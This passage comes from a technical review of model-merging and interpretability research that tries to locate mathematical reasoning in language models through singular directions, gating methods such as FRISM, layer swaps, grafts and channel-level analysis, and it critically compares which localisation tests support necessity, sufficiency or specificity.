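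The leading direction is not specific to reasoning in models that did learn by reinforcement, either. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, reduced four such models to their leading directions and tested them on instruction following, general knowledge and safety. Of the 16 scores, 15 fell, by 3 to 7 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. The drop could also come from scaling up the leading direction to match the size of the whole change. If that direction holds 9% to 18% of the energy, as in the models that Ji and colleagues examined, the scaling makes it 2.4 to 3.3 times as strong as it was after training. Under either explanation, a direction that is enough for maths can also affect many other abilities.

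### A separate gate for each direction

Huang and colleagues, who also retested IP-Merging, argue that a layer is too coarse a unit for transferring reasoning. They added directions of one rank at a time from the task matrices of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after scaling each direction to the size of the whole task matrix. They varied the strength and measured accuracy on R1-OneVision, a benchmark of reasoning about images. Different directions worked best at different strengths, and a second donor model gave a similar result.

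This favours setting the strength separately for each direction, although it is only one benchmark and some of the differences may be noise. Scaling also changes the question. It shows what a weak direction would do if it were strong, which may be quite unlike what it does in the donor. (The printed formula divides by squared sizes, which would make the weakest directions the largest additions. The text describes equal sizes, so this is probably a misprint.)

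Their method, FRISM, gives every direction its own gate:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\lambda\sum_i s(g_i)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here $W_{\text{VLM}}$ is the vision-language model's weight matrix, and $s$ is the sigmoid function, which turns the learned number $g_i$ into a value between 0 and 1. The factor $\lambda$ sets the overall strength and ranges from 0.1 to 0.2. The singular vectors and values stay fixed. A 7B model has about 530,000 gates, and training them takes half an hour on one GPU.

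The training uses no maths problems, and neither part of its objective measures reasoning. One part penalises differences between the merged model's answers and the original's on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. By itself, this penalty would close every gate. The other part rewards a larger total addition, on the theory that moving closer to the donor's weights also transfers the donor's reasoning.

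Huang and colleagues analyse which gates should open. Let $B_i=\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ be one piece of the donor's change, $h_i$ a measure of how much it disturbs the visual answers, and $\alpha$ the weight on the reward for size. For small changes that don't interact, a gate opens if

$$h_i<2\alpha\,\|B_i\|_F^2 .$$

They infer that a strong direction, which they treat as an important part of the donor's reasoning, passes more easily. But $h_i$ also grows with the square of the strength. Writing $h_i=\sigma_i^2c_i$, where $c_i$ is the disturbance at unit strength, and using $\|B_i\|_F^2=\sigma_i^2$, the condition becomes

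$$\sigma_i^2c_i<2\alpha\,\sigma_i^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_i<2\alpha .$$

The strength cancels out, so whether a gate should open depends only on how little the direction disturbs answers about photographs, though the strength may affect how fast the gate moves during training. A direction that does nothing would pass this test. An open gate is therefore no evidence that a direction carries reasoning, and FRISM can't be used to locate reasoning, but it can add the donor's change with less damage.

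The ablations on the 7B model show how much the separate gates help. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Version | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU | R1-OneVision | MMStar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 68.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 | 55.1 | 34.6 | 60.1 | 47.4 |
| one gate per matrix | 67.5 | 39.9 | 26.7 | 55.8 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 47.9 |
| separate gates, no reward for size | 68.3 | 41.5 | 25.6 | 55.2 | 35.4 | 60.7 | 47.8 |
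| full FRISM | 70.3 | 41.8 | 26.4 | 57.8 | 37.5 | 62.4 | 49.4 |

Using a separate gate for each direction scored 1.5 points higher on average than using a single gate per matrix. The gain comes from four of the six benchmarks, with almost no difference on MathVision and R1-OneVision. The gap is probably too large to be luck in the choice of questions, but another training run might give a different one. Separate gates probably help because a single gate treats all of a matrix's directions alike, so a few harmful directions can limit how much of the rest it admits. Separate gates might also have scored higher because they admitted a larger change overall, and a comparison at equal total size would test this.

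To test whether singular directions are better units than arbitrary ones, Huang and colleagues also ran a control on the 3B model in which they split the donor's task vector with random masks instead of SVD. MathVista accuracy was 41.3% with random masks and 45.0% with singular directions, compared with 40.5% for the original model. SVD also scored higher on MMStar and R1-OneVision, by smaller margins of 1.5 and 1.1 points.

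Random masks are a weak baseline, however. Each random group of weights contains a little of every singular direction, so its gate can't let one direction through and block another. A harder test would randomly rotate the singular directions within the space they span and give each rotated direction its own gate. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from having many low-rank pieces to choose from, rather than from the singular vectors themselves.

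At least part of what the gates let through seems to be a habit of checking answers, which would help with maths without being a mathematical skill. After a merge with QwQ-32B, a model that often rechecks its own work, the 32B vision-language model wrote "re-examine" 122 times on the MathVision problems, up from 9, and "however" 2,097 times, up from 1,225. Its accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.6%.

### Why a strong direction can have little effect

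Compression by SVD and the corresponding-angle score both rank directions by singular value, although a direction's effect also depends on how often the matching inputs occur. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Essential Subspace Merging for Multi-Task Learning*, give the exact relationship. Removing direction $i$ takes $\sigma_i u_i(v_i^\top x)$ out of the matrix's output for the input $x$. Since $u_i$ has length 1, the expected squared change in the output is

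$$\sigma_i^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top x)^2\big],$$

the squared singular value times the mean squared projection of real inputs on the right singular vector. The left singular vectors are perpendicular, so the losses from removing several directions simply add up.

Suppose a task matrix has one direction of strength 5 and another of strength 2. Out of every 100 tokens, 1 has a component of size 1 along the first direction, 50 others have a component of size 1 along the second, and the rest have no component along either.

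| Direction | Squared strength | Mean squared projection | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| strength 5, rarely met | 25 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| strength 2, often met | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

SVD lists the weaker direction second, but on average it matters eight times as much as the first. A corresponding-angle score based on the first direction would compare the two models on a direction that hardly affects what either does with ordinary text.

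An average over tokens can also mislead, because it can hide an important change at a single token. If the only token whose activation has a large component along the strong direction is the operator in an equation, a change of size 5 there could decide the answer. A large change in one matrix's output may also make no difference to the final answer if later layers don't use it. The formula is a better guide than the singular value because it measures the effect on the matrix's output, but it doesn't measure the effect on the skill itself.

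Strength is more informative about whole matrices, at least in one experiment on image classifiers. In *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) added a fine-tuned model's task matrices to the pretrained model one at a time. Starting with the largest changes worked best, and adding the smallest ones at the end lowered accuracy. The order still mattered after they scaled all the matrices to the same size, so the largest changes seem to have had more useful directions as well. Choosing the matrices that changed most would be a simple alternative to choosing those where two models agree, and it doesn't require a second model. However, the individual weights that moved furthest were a poor choice in Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts.

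### Ranking directions by their effect on real inputs

Li and colleagues build their merging method on the formula. They run 32 unlabelled examples of a task through the fine-tuned model and record the inputs to each matrix as the rows of $X$. The contribution of the weight change to the outputs is then

$$\Delta O = X\,\Delta W^\top .$$

They find the output directions along which $\Delta O$ is largest, keep the leading ones, and discard the part of the task matrix that writes to the others. For a given number of directions, no other linear approximation changes the outputs less on those inputs. In the example above, the method would rank the direction of strength 2 first.

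The last step makes the retained directions of different tasks more nearly perpendicular before combining them. Li and colleagues compared the full method with a version that chooses the directions by plain SVD:

| Merged models | Plain SVD | Chosen by output change |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, average of 20 image tasks | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| RoBERTa, average of 8 language tasks | 66.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, average of 5 skills | 43.2 | 45.4 |
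| Llama-3.2-3B, maths only | 51.8 | 54.1 |

Using real inputs helped in every row, including maths, though by very different amounts. Leaving out the truncation lowered the image average to 76.3% and the Llama maths score to 52.1%. Evidently, directions that contribute almost nothing to their own task can lower the merged model's performance when directions from many tasks are added together. IP-Merging has only one donor, so this should affect it less.

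PAVE, which An, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Purifying Task Vectors in Knowledge-Aware Subspace for Model Merging*, also uses recorded inputs. It forms the matrix $C=XX^\top$, whose entries show which input coordinates are active together (here the inputs are the columns of $X$), and applies SVD to the product of the fine-tuned weights and $C$. It keeps the leading $r$ pieces, undoes the multiplication and subtracts the base weights:

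$$\Delta W_{\text{PAVE}}=\mathrm{SVD}_r(W_{\text{ft}}\,C)\,C^{-1}-W_0 .$$

Unlike the output-error formula, PAVE multiplies by $C$ instead of its square root, which gives common inputs extra weight. In the example, the second direction's squared size would be 400 times the first's instead of 8 times. PAVE also differs by decomposing the whole fine-tuned matrix, so the pieces it discards include pretrained weights that the task doesn't use. Its "purified" task vector therefore removes old abilities as well as adding new ones, and its leading directions may not be ones that fine-tuning changed.

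The results vary greatly with the task and the merging method. On eight language tasks with RoBERTa, PAVE raised the average for EMR-Merging from 80.2% to 84.3%. More than half of that gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical. With ordinary task arithmetic, PAVE raised the average by 0.07 points. When An and colleagues merged a maths model with a code model, PAVE raised accuracy on GSM8K from 34.3% to 34.5%, a difference of two or three problems. The maths model alone scored 54.9%.

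An and colleagues also pruned RoBERTa models for six tasks, using inputs from each model's own task to choose the directions, and then repeated this with inputs from the grammar task. The wrong inputs made performance much worse on all the tasks. So the directions a model needs depend on the task, and can't be identified from singular values alone. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that their method is robust to the choice of examples. The two findings may be compatible, because Li and colleagues decompose only the change from fine-tuning, which already reflects the task, while An and colleagues have to pick out one task's directions from the model's full weights.

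The main convenience of comparing singular vectors is that it needs only weights. Both methods lose this because they require running each model on examples. One used only 32 unlabelled examples per task, but PAVE used 512 for maths and code and 4,096 for the language tasks. Both methods also still have the problem of the average input, since ranking directions by output change can move a direction that lies along the average input higher up the list. Li and colleagues deliberately keep the average output change, which they regard as part of what the task contributes.

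For localisation, the more useful step would be to record inputs from two sources, maths problems and ordinary text, and compare a direction's effect on them:

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{maths}}\big[(v_i^\top x)^2\big]}{\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[(v_i^\top x)^2\big]} .$$

The singular value cancels out of the ratio again. A direction with a ratio near 1 responds to text in general, even if it is strong and closely matches a direction in another model. A direction with a high ratio would be a candidate for carrying mathematical skill, but it might respond only to digits or equation formatting. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the direction and test whether the model gets worse at solving problems while still reading them correctly.

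## Comparing the selected layers with other evidence

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the matrices selected by agreement between singular vectors are mostly MLP matrices in layers 17 to 31. Other researchers have looked for mathematical reasoning by disabling layers, copying them between models or recording a network's activity, and many of them also locate it in the middle or later layers. But "middle to late" can cover more than half of a network, and the methods' more precise results often differ.

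### Disabling layers and swapping them back

*Bring Reason to Vision* is the closest comparison because it also merged a maths model into a version of LLaVA. It gave a weight of 0.9 to the task vector of LLaVA-NeXT-8B and 0.1 to that of Dart-Math, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on maths problems. Accuracy on MathVista's maths questions rose from 25.4% to 28.9%, but accuracy on its general questions fell from 51.7% to 48.7%.

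To find out where the gain came from, the researchers put LLaVA's original weights back into the merged model one layer at a time. Maths accuracy dropped noticeably from about layer 5 onwards. They describe these layers as middle to late, but the range includes all but the first few of the 32 layers.

They also tried overwriting all the weights in a layer's MLP or attention with one small constant, which effectively disables it. In the original LLaVA, this time the early-to-middle layers mattered most, and disabling them lowered accuracy by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on maths. The two results are compatible because swapping weights back shows where the added maths changes matter, whereas disabling a layer also removes whatever the model needs to read the image, which it must do to solve the problem.

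Disabling almost any layer lowered maths accuracy more in the merged model than in the original. The researchers conclude that merging brought reasoning to nearly all layers. Some of the difference could arise because the merged model's accuracy was 3.5 points higher to begin with. If disabling a layer reduces both models to guessing, the merged model loses 3.5 points more.

Text-only problems avoid the complication of reading images. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) skipped each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in turn while the model solved problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Errors rose most when they skipped layers in the last third, 19 to 27. But they capped answers at 128 tokens, which is short for a worked solution, so the test may partly measure whether the model can still reach an answer quickly. They also warn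 that high sensitivity shows "necessity under intervention, not sufficiency or exclusive responsibility".

A separate experiment tested transfer in three vision-language models that had gone through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. The layers were divided into thirds, and some of the thirds were copied from the final model into the version that had only had supervised training. The table shows the change in accuracy on text-only maths, in percentage points.

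| Thirds copied | OpenMMReasoner | MMR1 | ReVisual-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | −5 | +19 | +4 |
| middle | +2 | −4 | +5 |
| late | −5 | +4 | +3 |
| early and middle | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| early and late | −5 | +12 | +7 |
| middle and late | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| all (the final model) | 0 | +2 | +7 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the middle and late thirds, because copying both was the only choice that improved every model in text-only maths. It also improved every model on a second measure, the share of visual maths problems that a model solves both from the image and from a written description of it. But copying the early and middle thirds did about as well, with average gains of 2.3 points in text-only maths, compared with 2.7 for the middle and late thirds, and 4.7 points on the second measure, compared with 4.0. The largest gain in the table came from copying only the early third, which took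 MMR1 from 60% to 79%, far above the final model's 62%. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests tests of around 100 questions, so a difference of several points could easily be due to chance.

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with one third of the layers frozen. Reinforcement learning had originally raised text-only maths accuracy from 26% to 34%, and accuracy still reached 34% with the late layers frozen. It reached 36% or 38% with the early or middle layers frozen. On the second measure, the gain was six points with the late layers frozen, compared with eight without freezing. These results don't support the paper's claim that the gains disappeared when the late layers were frozen. Training seems able to improve reasoning whichever third of the layers is frozen.

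### Copying a span of layers into another model

In one study, agreement between weight changes led to a useful choice of layers. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in each of six languages. The training data, about 10 billion tokens per language, was a set of English reasoning examples and its translations. For each layer, they computed the cosine between each pair of the six weight changes. The cosine was low at both ends of the network and averaged about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22 of 36 (counting from 0, as all these studies seem to).

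They report a second statistic as well, based on SVD. They stacked the six weight changes as the rows of a matrix and found that its leading direction held 65% to 74% of the squared size in those layers. This adds little to the cosine. If the six changes have equal size and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the leading direction's share is

$$\frac{1+5c}{6},$$

which is 0.67 for a cosine of 0.6.

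Next, they replaced ten-layer windows of the French model with the same layers of the English model, which reasons better. Accuracy rose substantially only when the window included the middle layers. Windows that extended beyond layer 22 made the model stop reasoning in French. Copying layers 13 to 22 raised the average over five French benchmarks from 72.4% to 74.7%. They picked this window using the French results, but it also improved results by 2.6 points in German, 2.4 in Spanish and 2.1 in Swahili. For Chinese, they had to use a slightly narrower window, and the gain was 0.8 points.

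This is the best evidence that agreement between weight changes can help to choose layers. But when Lasbordes and colleagues copied the layers from the German or Chinese model into the French one, the improvement vanished. The middle layers of those models presumably agree with the French ones about as well as the English layers do. If two weight changes agreed perfectly and had the same size, swapping them would do nothing. So the gain must come from something in the English layers that the French ones lack. Agreement may show where two models are similar enough to exchange layers safely, but not which layers hold the better skill.

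Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, chose layers by their activity instead. They used six sets of models, each with a pretrained base, an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning-trained version. For each set, they:

- ran 87 maths problems through the base and the reasoning-trained model, recording activity at 11 points in every layer;
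- measured how similar the activity was between every two points in the same model;
- compressed these similarities into one coordinate per point, so that points with similar relationships to the rest of the network got similar coordinates;
- selected a run of neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the two models.

They then copied every weight in the selected layers from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one. The last column of the table shows the layers they would have copied if they had selected layers by the size of the weight change.

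| Model | Layers in total | Selected by activity | Position in the network | Selected by weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 26 | 16–24 | 62–96% | 0–8 |
| Qwen 7B | 28 | 12–18 | 43–68% | 18–24 |
| Ministral 8B | 34 | 25–31 | 74–94% | 1–7 |
| Llama 8B | 32 | 15–22 | 47–72% | 21–28 |
| Qwen 14B | 48 | 25–31 | 52–67% | 1–7 |
| Ministral 14B | 40 | 16–21 | 40–55% | 0–5 |

On average, the grafts raised accuracy by 3.2 points on the 87 problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Grafts of the same width that missed the selected layers lowered accuracy. IP-Merging lacks this kind of control. The gains don't seem to come only from longer answers. When Lee and colleagues made the ungrafted models keep writing by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped early, accuracy didn't consistently improve as much.

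The size of a layer's weight change did not predict whether it was selected. Across twelve comparisons, the median correlation between a layer's weight change and its shift in activity was −0.014. Grafts placed where the weights had changed most did worse in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark, by 7.1 points on average. This shows that measurements of weights and of activity can single out completely different layers. It isn't direct evidence against singular vectors, because the corresponding-angle score depends only on direction.

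These models could be used to test the score directly. Each set has two fine-tuned models with a common ancestor, and Lee and colleagues have already grafted layers at 85 positions across the six sets. Someone would only need to compute the corresponding-angle scores and check whether grafts worked better where the scores were high.

Selecting layers by activity also has weaknesses. For Llama 8B, the usual cut-off selected 15 of the 32 layers, so Lee and colleagues raised it to get a narrower span. When they measured the shift from the instruction-tuned model instead of the base, the selected layers in all three Ministral models moved to the first 14 and did not overlap with the original choice. However, grafts that covered most or all of these new spans did worse than the original ones, which favours the original choice. In a seventh model, OLMo 3 7B, grafts from the final stage of supervised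 reasoning training improved the base model at 10 of the 13 positions tried. The base model solved 34.7 of the 87 problems on average. Grafting layers 8 to 14, the span that Lee and colleagues followed through training, raised this to 41.7, but grafting layers 22 to 28 raised it to 44.7.

### Why the middle of the network is a likely answer

The layers at either end of a network are hard to swap, whatever skill the researcher is looking for. In OLMo, grafting the first seven layers reduced the number of problems solved from 34.7 to 22.3, and grafting layers 24 to 30 reduced it to 12.3. When Lee and colleagues copied reasoning layers into a medical model, grafts near the start lowered both maths and medical accuracy, and replacing the last eight layers often made the model repeat itself. Lasbordes and colleagues found that later windows changed the language of the reasoning. If swaps at the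 ends break something basic, a search for the best place to swap will tend to end up in the middle for almost any skill.

Grafts at the selected layers did better partly because they did less damage. Over the six main sets, the instruction-tuned models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before the graft, compared with 82.2% for grafts elsewhere. With grafts at the selected layers, the models also solved more of the problems they had previously failed, 18.1% compared with 10.0%.

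The medical results raise doubt about whether the selected layers are specific to one skill. Lee and colleagues applied their analysis to UltraMedical, a version of Llama 8B specialised in medicine, using medical questions as input. It selected layers 13 to 18, four of which were also among the layers it had selected for reasoning in the same network (15 to 22). Medical exams require reasoning, which could explain the overlap. But both shifts were measured from the same base model, so the analysis may also be finding layers that change with almost any further training.

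### Choosing channels and single weights

A method that examines units smaller than layers can still find an ability spread across the network. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran the same questions through both models and compared their channels, the individual outputs of each weight matrix. They treated the 1% of channels that differed most as specific to an ability. These channels came from all over the network, and no layer or type of matrix dominated.

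Only 3.8% to 5.6% of these channels were also among the 1% whose weights differed most. That is more than the 1% expected by chance, but still very little. One reason is that a channel's output also depends on earlier layers. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the channel's weights in the two models, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ its inputs. The difference in output is

$$w_2^\top x_2-w_1^\top x_1=(w_2-w_1)^\top x_2+w_1^\top(x_2-x_1).$$

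The first term comes from changes in the channel's own weights. The second comes from earlier layers and can be large even if the channel's weights are identical in both models. A method based on activity can therefore select channels that only pass on a change made elsewhere. Comparing weights avoids that mistake, but it can select weight changes that hardly affect what the model does.

The channels for different abilities seem to depend more on language than on subject, although Jin and colleagues describe them as naturally disentangled. In their results, English maths and English science shared 68% of their channels, and Arabic maths and Arabic science shared 81%, while English maths and Arabic maths shared only 25%.

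The selected channels transferred some ability. The maths model had become poor at science questions in nine languages, averaging 12.3% accuracy against the general model's 25.5%. Copying part of the general model's weights back into the selected channels, which hold 4.7% of all parameters, raised this to 16.0% and lowered maths accuracy only from 88.2% to 87.4%. Three ordinary merging methods reached 13.0% to 13.4% on the science questions. One of them, DARE, keeps a random subset of the weight changes, so it is a rough control for the choice of channels.

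In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) looked for maths skill in individual weights. They scored each weight on GSM8K problems by multiplying its absolute value by the typical size of its input. They kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, except those that also scored highly on text unrelated to maths. They did this for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and for Qwen3-4B, in English, German, French and Hindi.

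Shomali and colleagues found that the sets of weights for different languages overlapped most in the intermediate layers, while the overlap in the first and last few layers was close to chance. This resembles the pattern that Lasbordes and colleagues found in weight changes. The similarity is encouraging because the two methods are so different. But overlap between languages shows where the model treats them alike, which isn't necessarily where it does most of the maths. Shomali and colleagues also start with the same proportion of weights from every layer, so their method isn't designed to show which layers matter most.

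They tested the selected weights by setting them to zero, which generally hurt maths much more than other abilities. When they zeroed random parts of the set, the damage grew roughly in proportion to the share removed, so the effect doesn't depend on a few critical weights. Two other results show that "maths" can be a loose description of what such a test finds. Making the selected weights slightly larger fixed some wrong answers, mainly by correcting the arithmetic while leaving the reasoning much the same. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing a very small set of "maths" weights improved the English GSM8K score, mostly because the model formatted its answers better.

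### MLP matrices or attention

Some evidence supports the MLP part of the location that singular vectors give. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, assigned maths to the middle layers, and language to the outer layers and, in one version, to all of the attention matrices. They based this on earlier interpretability work and tested it by fine-tuning four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on English maths problems while freezing different parts. These are the average accuracies on grade-school maths in English:

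| Weights trained | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 78.4 |
| all | 80.1 |
| all except the first 8 and last 4 layers | 79.8 |
| all except the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.7 |
| only the MLPs, without the first 6 and last 2 layers | 79.4 |
| only the first 8 and last 4 layers | 78.2 |

Training only the middle MLPs gained 1.0 point, compared with 1.7 for full training, and training the outer layers gained nothing. This fits the idea that maths training works mainly through the middle layers, and that changing the MLPs can produce much of the gain without any change to attention. But even full training gained less than two points, and the middle group is larger than the outer one, with 20 layers against 12 in a 32-layer model. No run trained only the attention matrices, so the results don't show that training MLPs works better than training attention.

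Other studies give no reason to prefer MLPs over attention. In *Bring Reason to Vision*, swapping weights back gave a similar pattern for the two, and Jin and colleagues found their channels in both MLPs and attention. Switching off a handful of attention heads can also remove much of a model's mathematical ability, so attention is necessary even if fine-tuning can leave it unchanged.

Bandarkar and Peng had more success with transfer. They trained one model on English maths and another on general text in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, then combined the middle layers of the first with the outer layers of the second. Average maths accuracy in the three languages rose from 19.0% to 21.5%, compared with 20.4% when they trained one model on both kinds of data. Freezing the layers they were going to discard lowered the merged model's accuracy to 20.4%. So even layers left out of the merged model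 can affect what the others learn, which makes it harder to say that a skill was learned in one place.

### How precise the agreement is

Expressing each result as a share of the network's depth makes the locations easier to compare.

| Evidence | Model | Layers | Position in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| singular-vector agreement | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mostly 17–31 of 32 | 53–100% |
| swapping merged layers back (*Bring Reason to Vision*) | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | about 5–31 of 32 | 16–100% |
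| skipping layers (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19–27 of 28 | 68–100% |
| copying layers between languages (Lasbordes and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 13–22 of 36 | 36–64% |
| grafting layers selected by activity (Lee and colleagues) | six models | 6 to 9 layers in each | between 40% and 96% |
| training with layers frozen (Bandarkar and Peng) | four models | all but the first 8 and last 4 | about 25–88% |
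| differences in activity (Jin and colleagues) | two Qwen2.5-7B models | all | 0–100% |

Nearly all of these methods give little importance to the first few layers, at least for the reasoning itself. They agree much less about the other layers than the phrase "middle to late" suggests. The layers that Lasbordes and colleagues copied all come before the most sensitive layers in Li and colleagues' experiment. Even within the Ministral family, the selected layers are at 40% to 55% of the depth in one model and 74% to 94% in another.

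Every range in the table overlaps with the one from singular vectors, but a randomly placed block covering a quarter of the network would overlap with layers 17 to 31 of 32 about 63% of the time. The different methods therefore offer some support for looking beyond the early layers, but almost none for the particular matrices that the score selects. The models and skills also differ from row to row, so some of the disagreement may be real variation between networks. Separating that variation from differences between the methods would require applying several of them to the same pair of models.

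### Locations where removal and transfer disagree

The layers a model relies on to use a skill or a fact can differ from the layers where changing the weights has the most effect, as Hase and colleagues found for single facts in 2023.

The medical model in Lee and colleagues' study is a newer example, and it involves a broad skill. Copying layers 13 to 18 from UltraMedical into the general instruction-tuned Llama raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the difference between the two models. Replacing the same layers of UltraMedical with the general model's didn't reduce its accuracy, which went from 73.0% to 73.8%. So these layers are enough to transfer much of the medical skill, but UltraMedical doesn't need its own version of them. Redundancy would explain both results. If either of two groups of layers is enough for the skill, copying one group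 transfers it, and replacing one group leaves the other in place. The study doesn't compare these results with medical grafts at other positions, though, so other layers might have transferred the skill just as well.

A claim that a skill is "located" in some layers therefore depends on the test behind it. The table shows which of the three senses of localisation each kind of test can support, if the researcher also tests other parts of the same size.

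| Test | Necessary for the skill | Sufficient to transfer it | Specific to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement between singular vectors | no | no | no |
| size of the weight change | no | no | no |
| activity on maths compared with other text | no | no | partly: shows a different response, but not a different function |
| skipping, zeroing or pruning | yes | no | yes, if other skills survive |
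| swapping merged weights back | yes, for the gain from merging | no | yes, if other gains survive |
| freezing one part during training | only for learning the skill in that training run | no | no |
| copying into another model | no | yes, for that receiver | yes, if other skills don't change |
| exchanging in both directions | yes | yes, for that receiver | yes, if other skills don't change |
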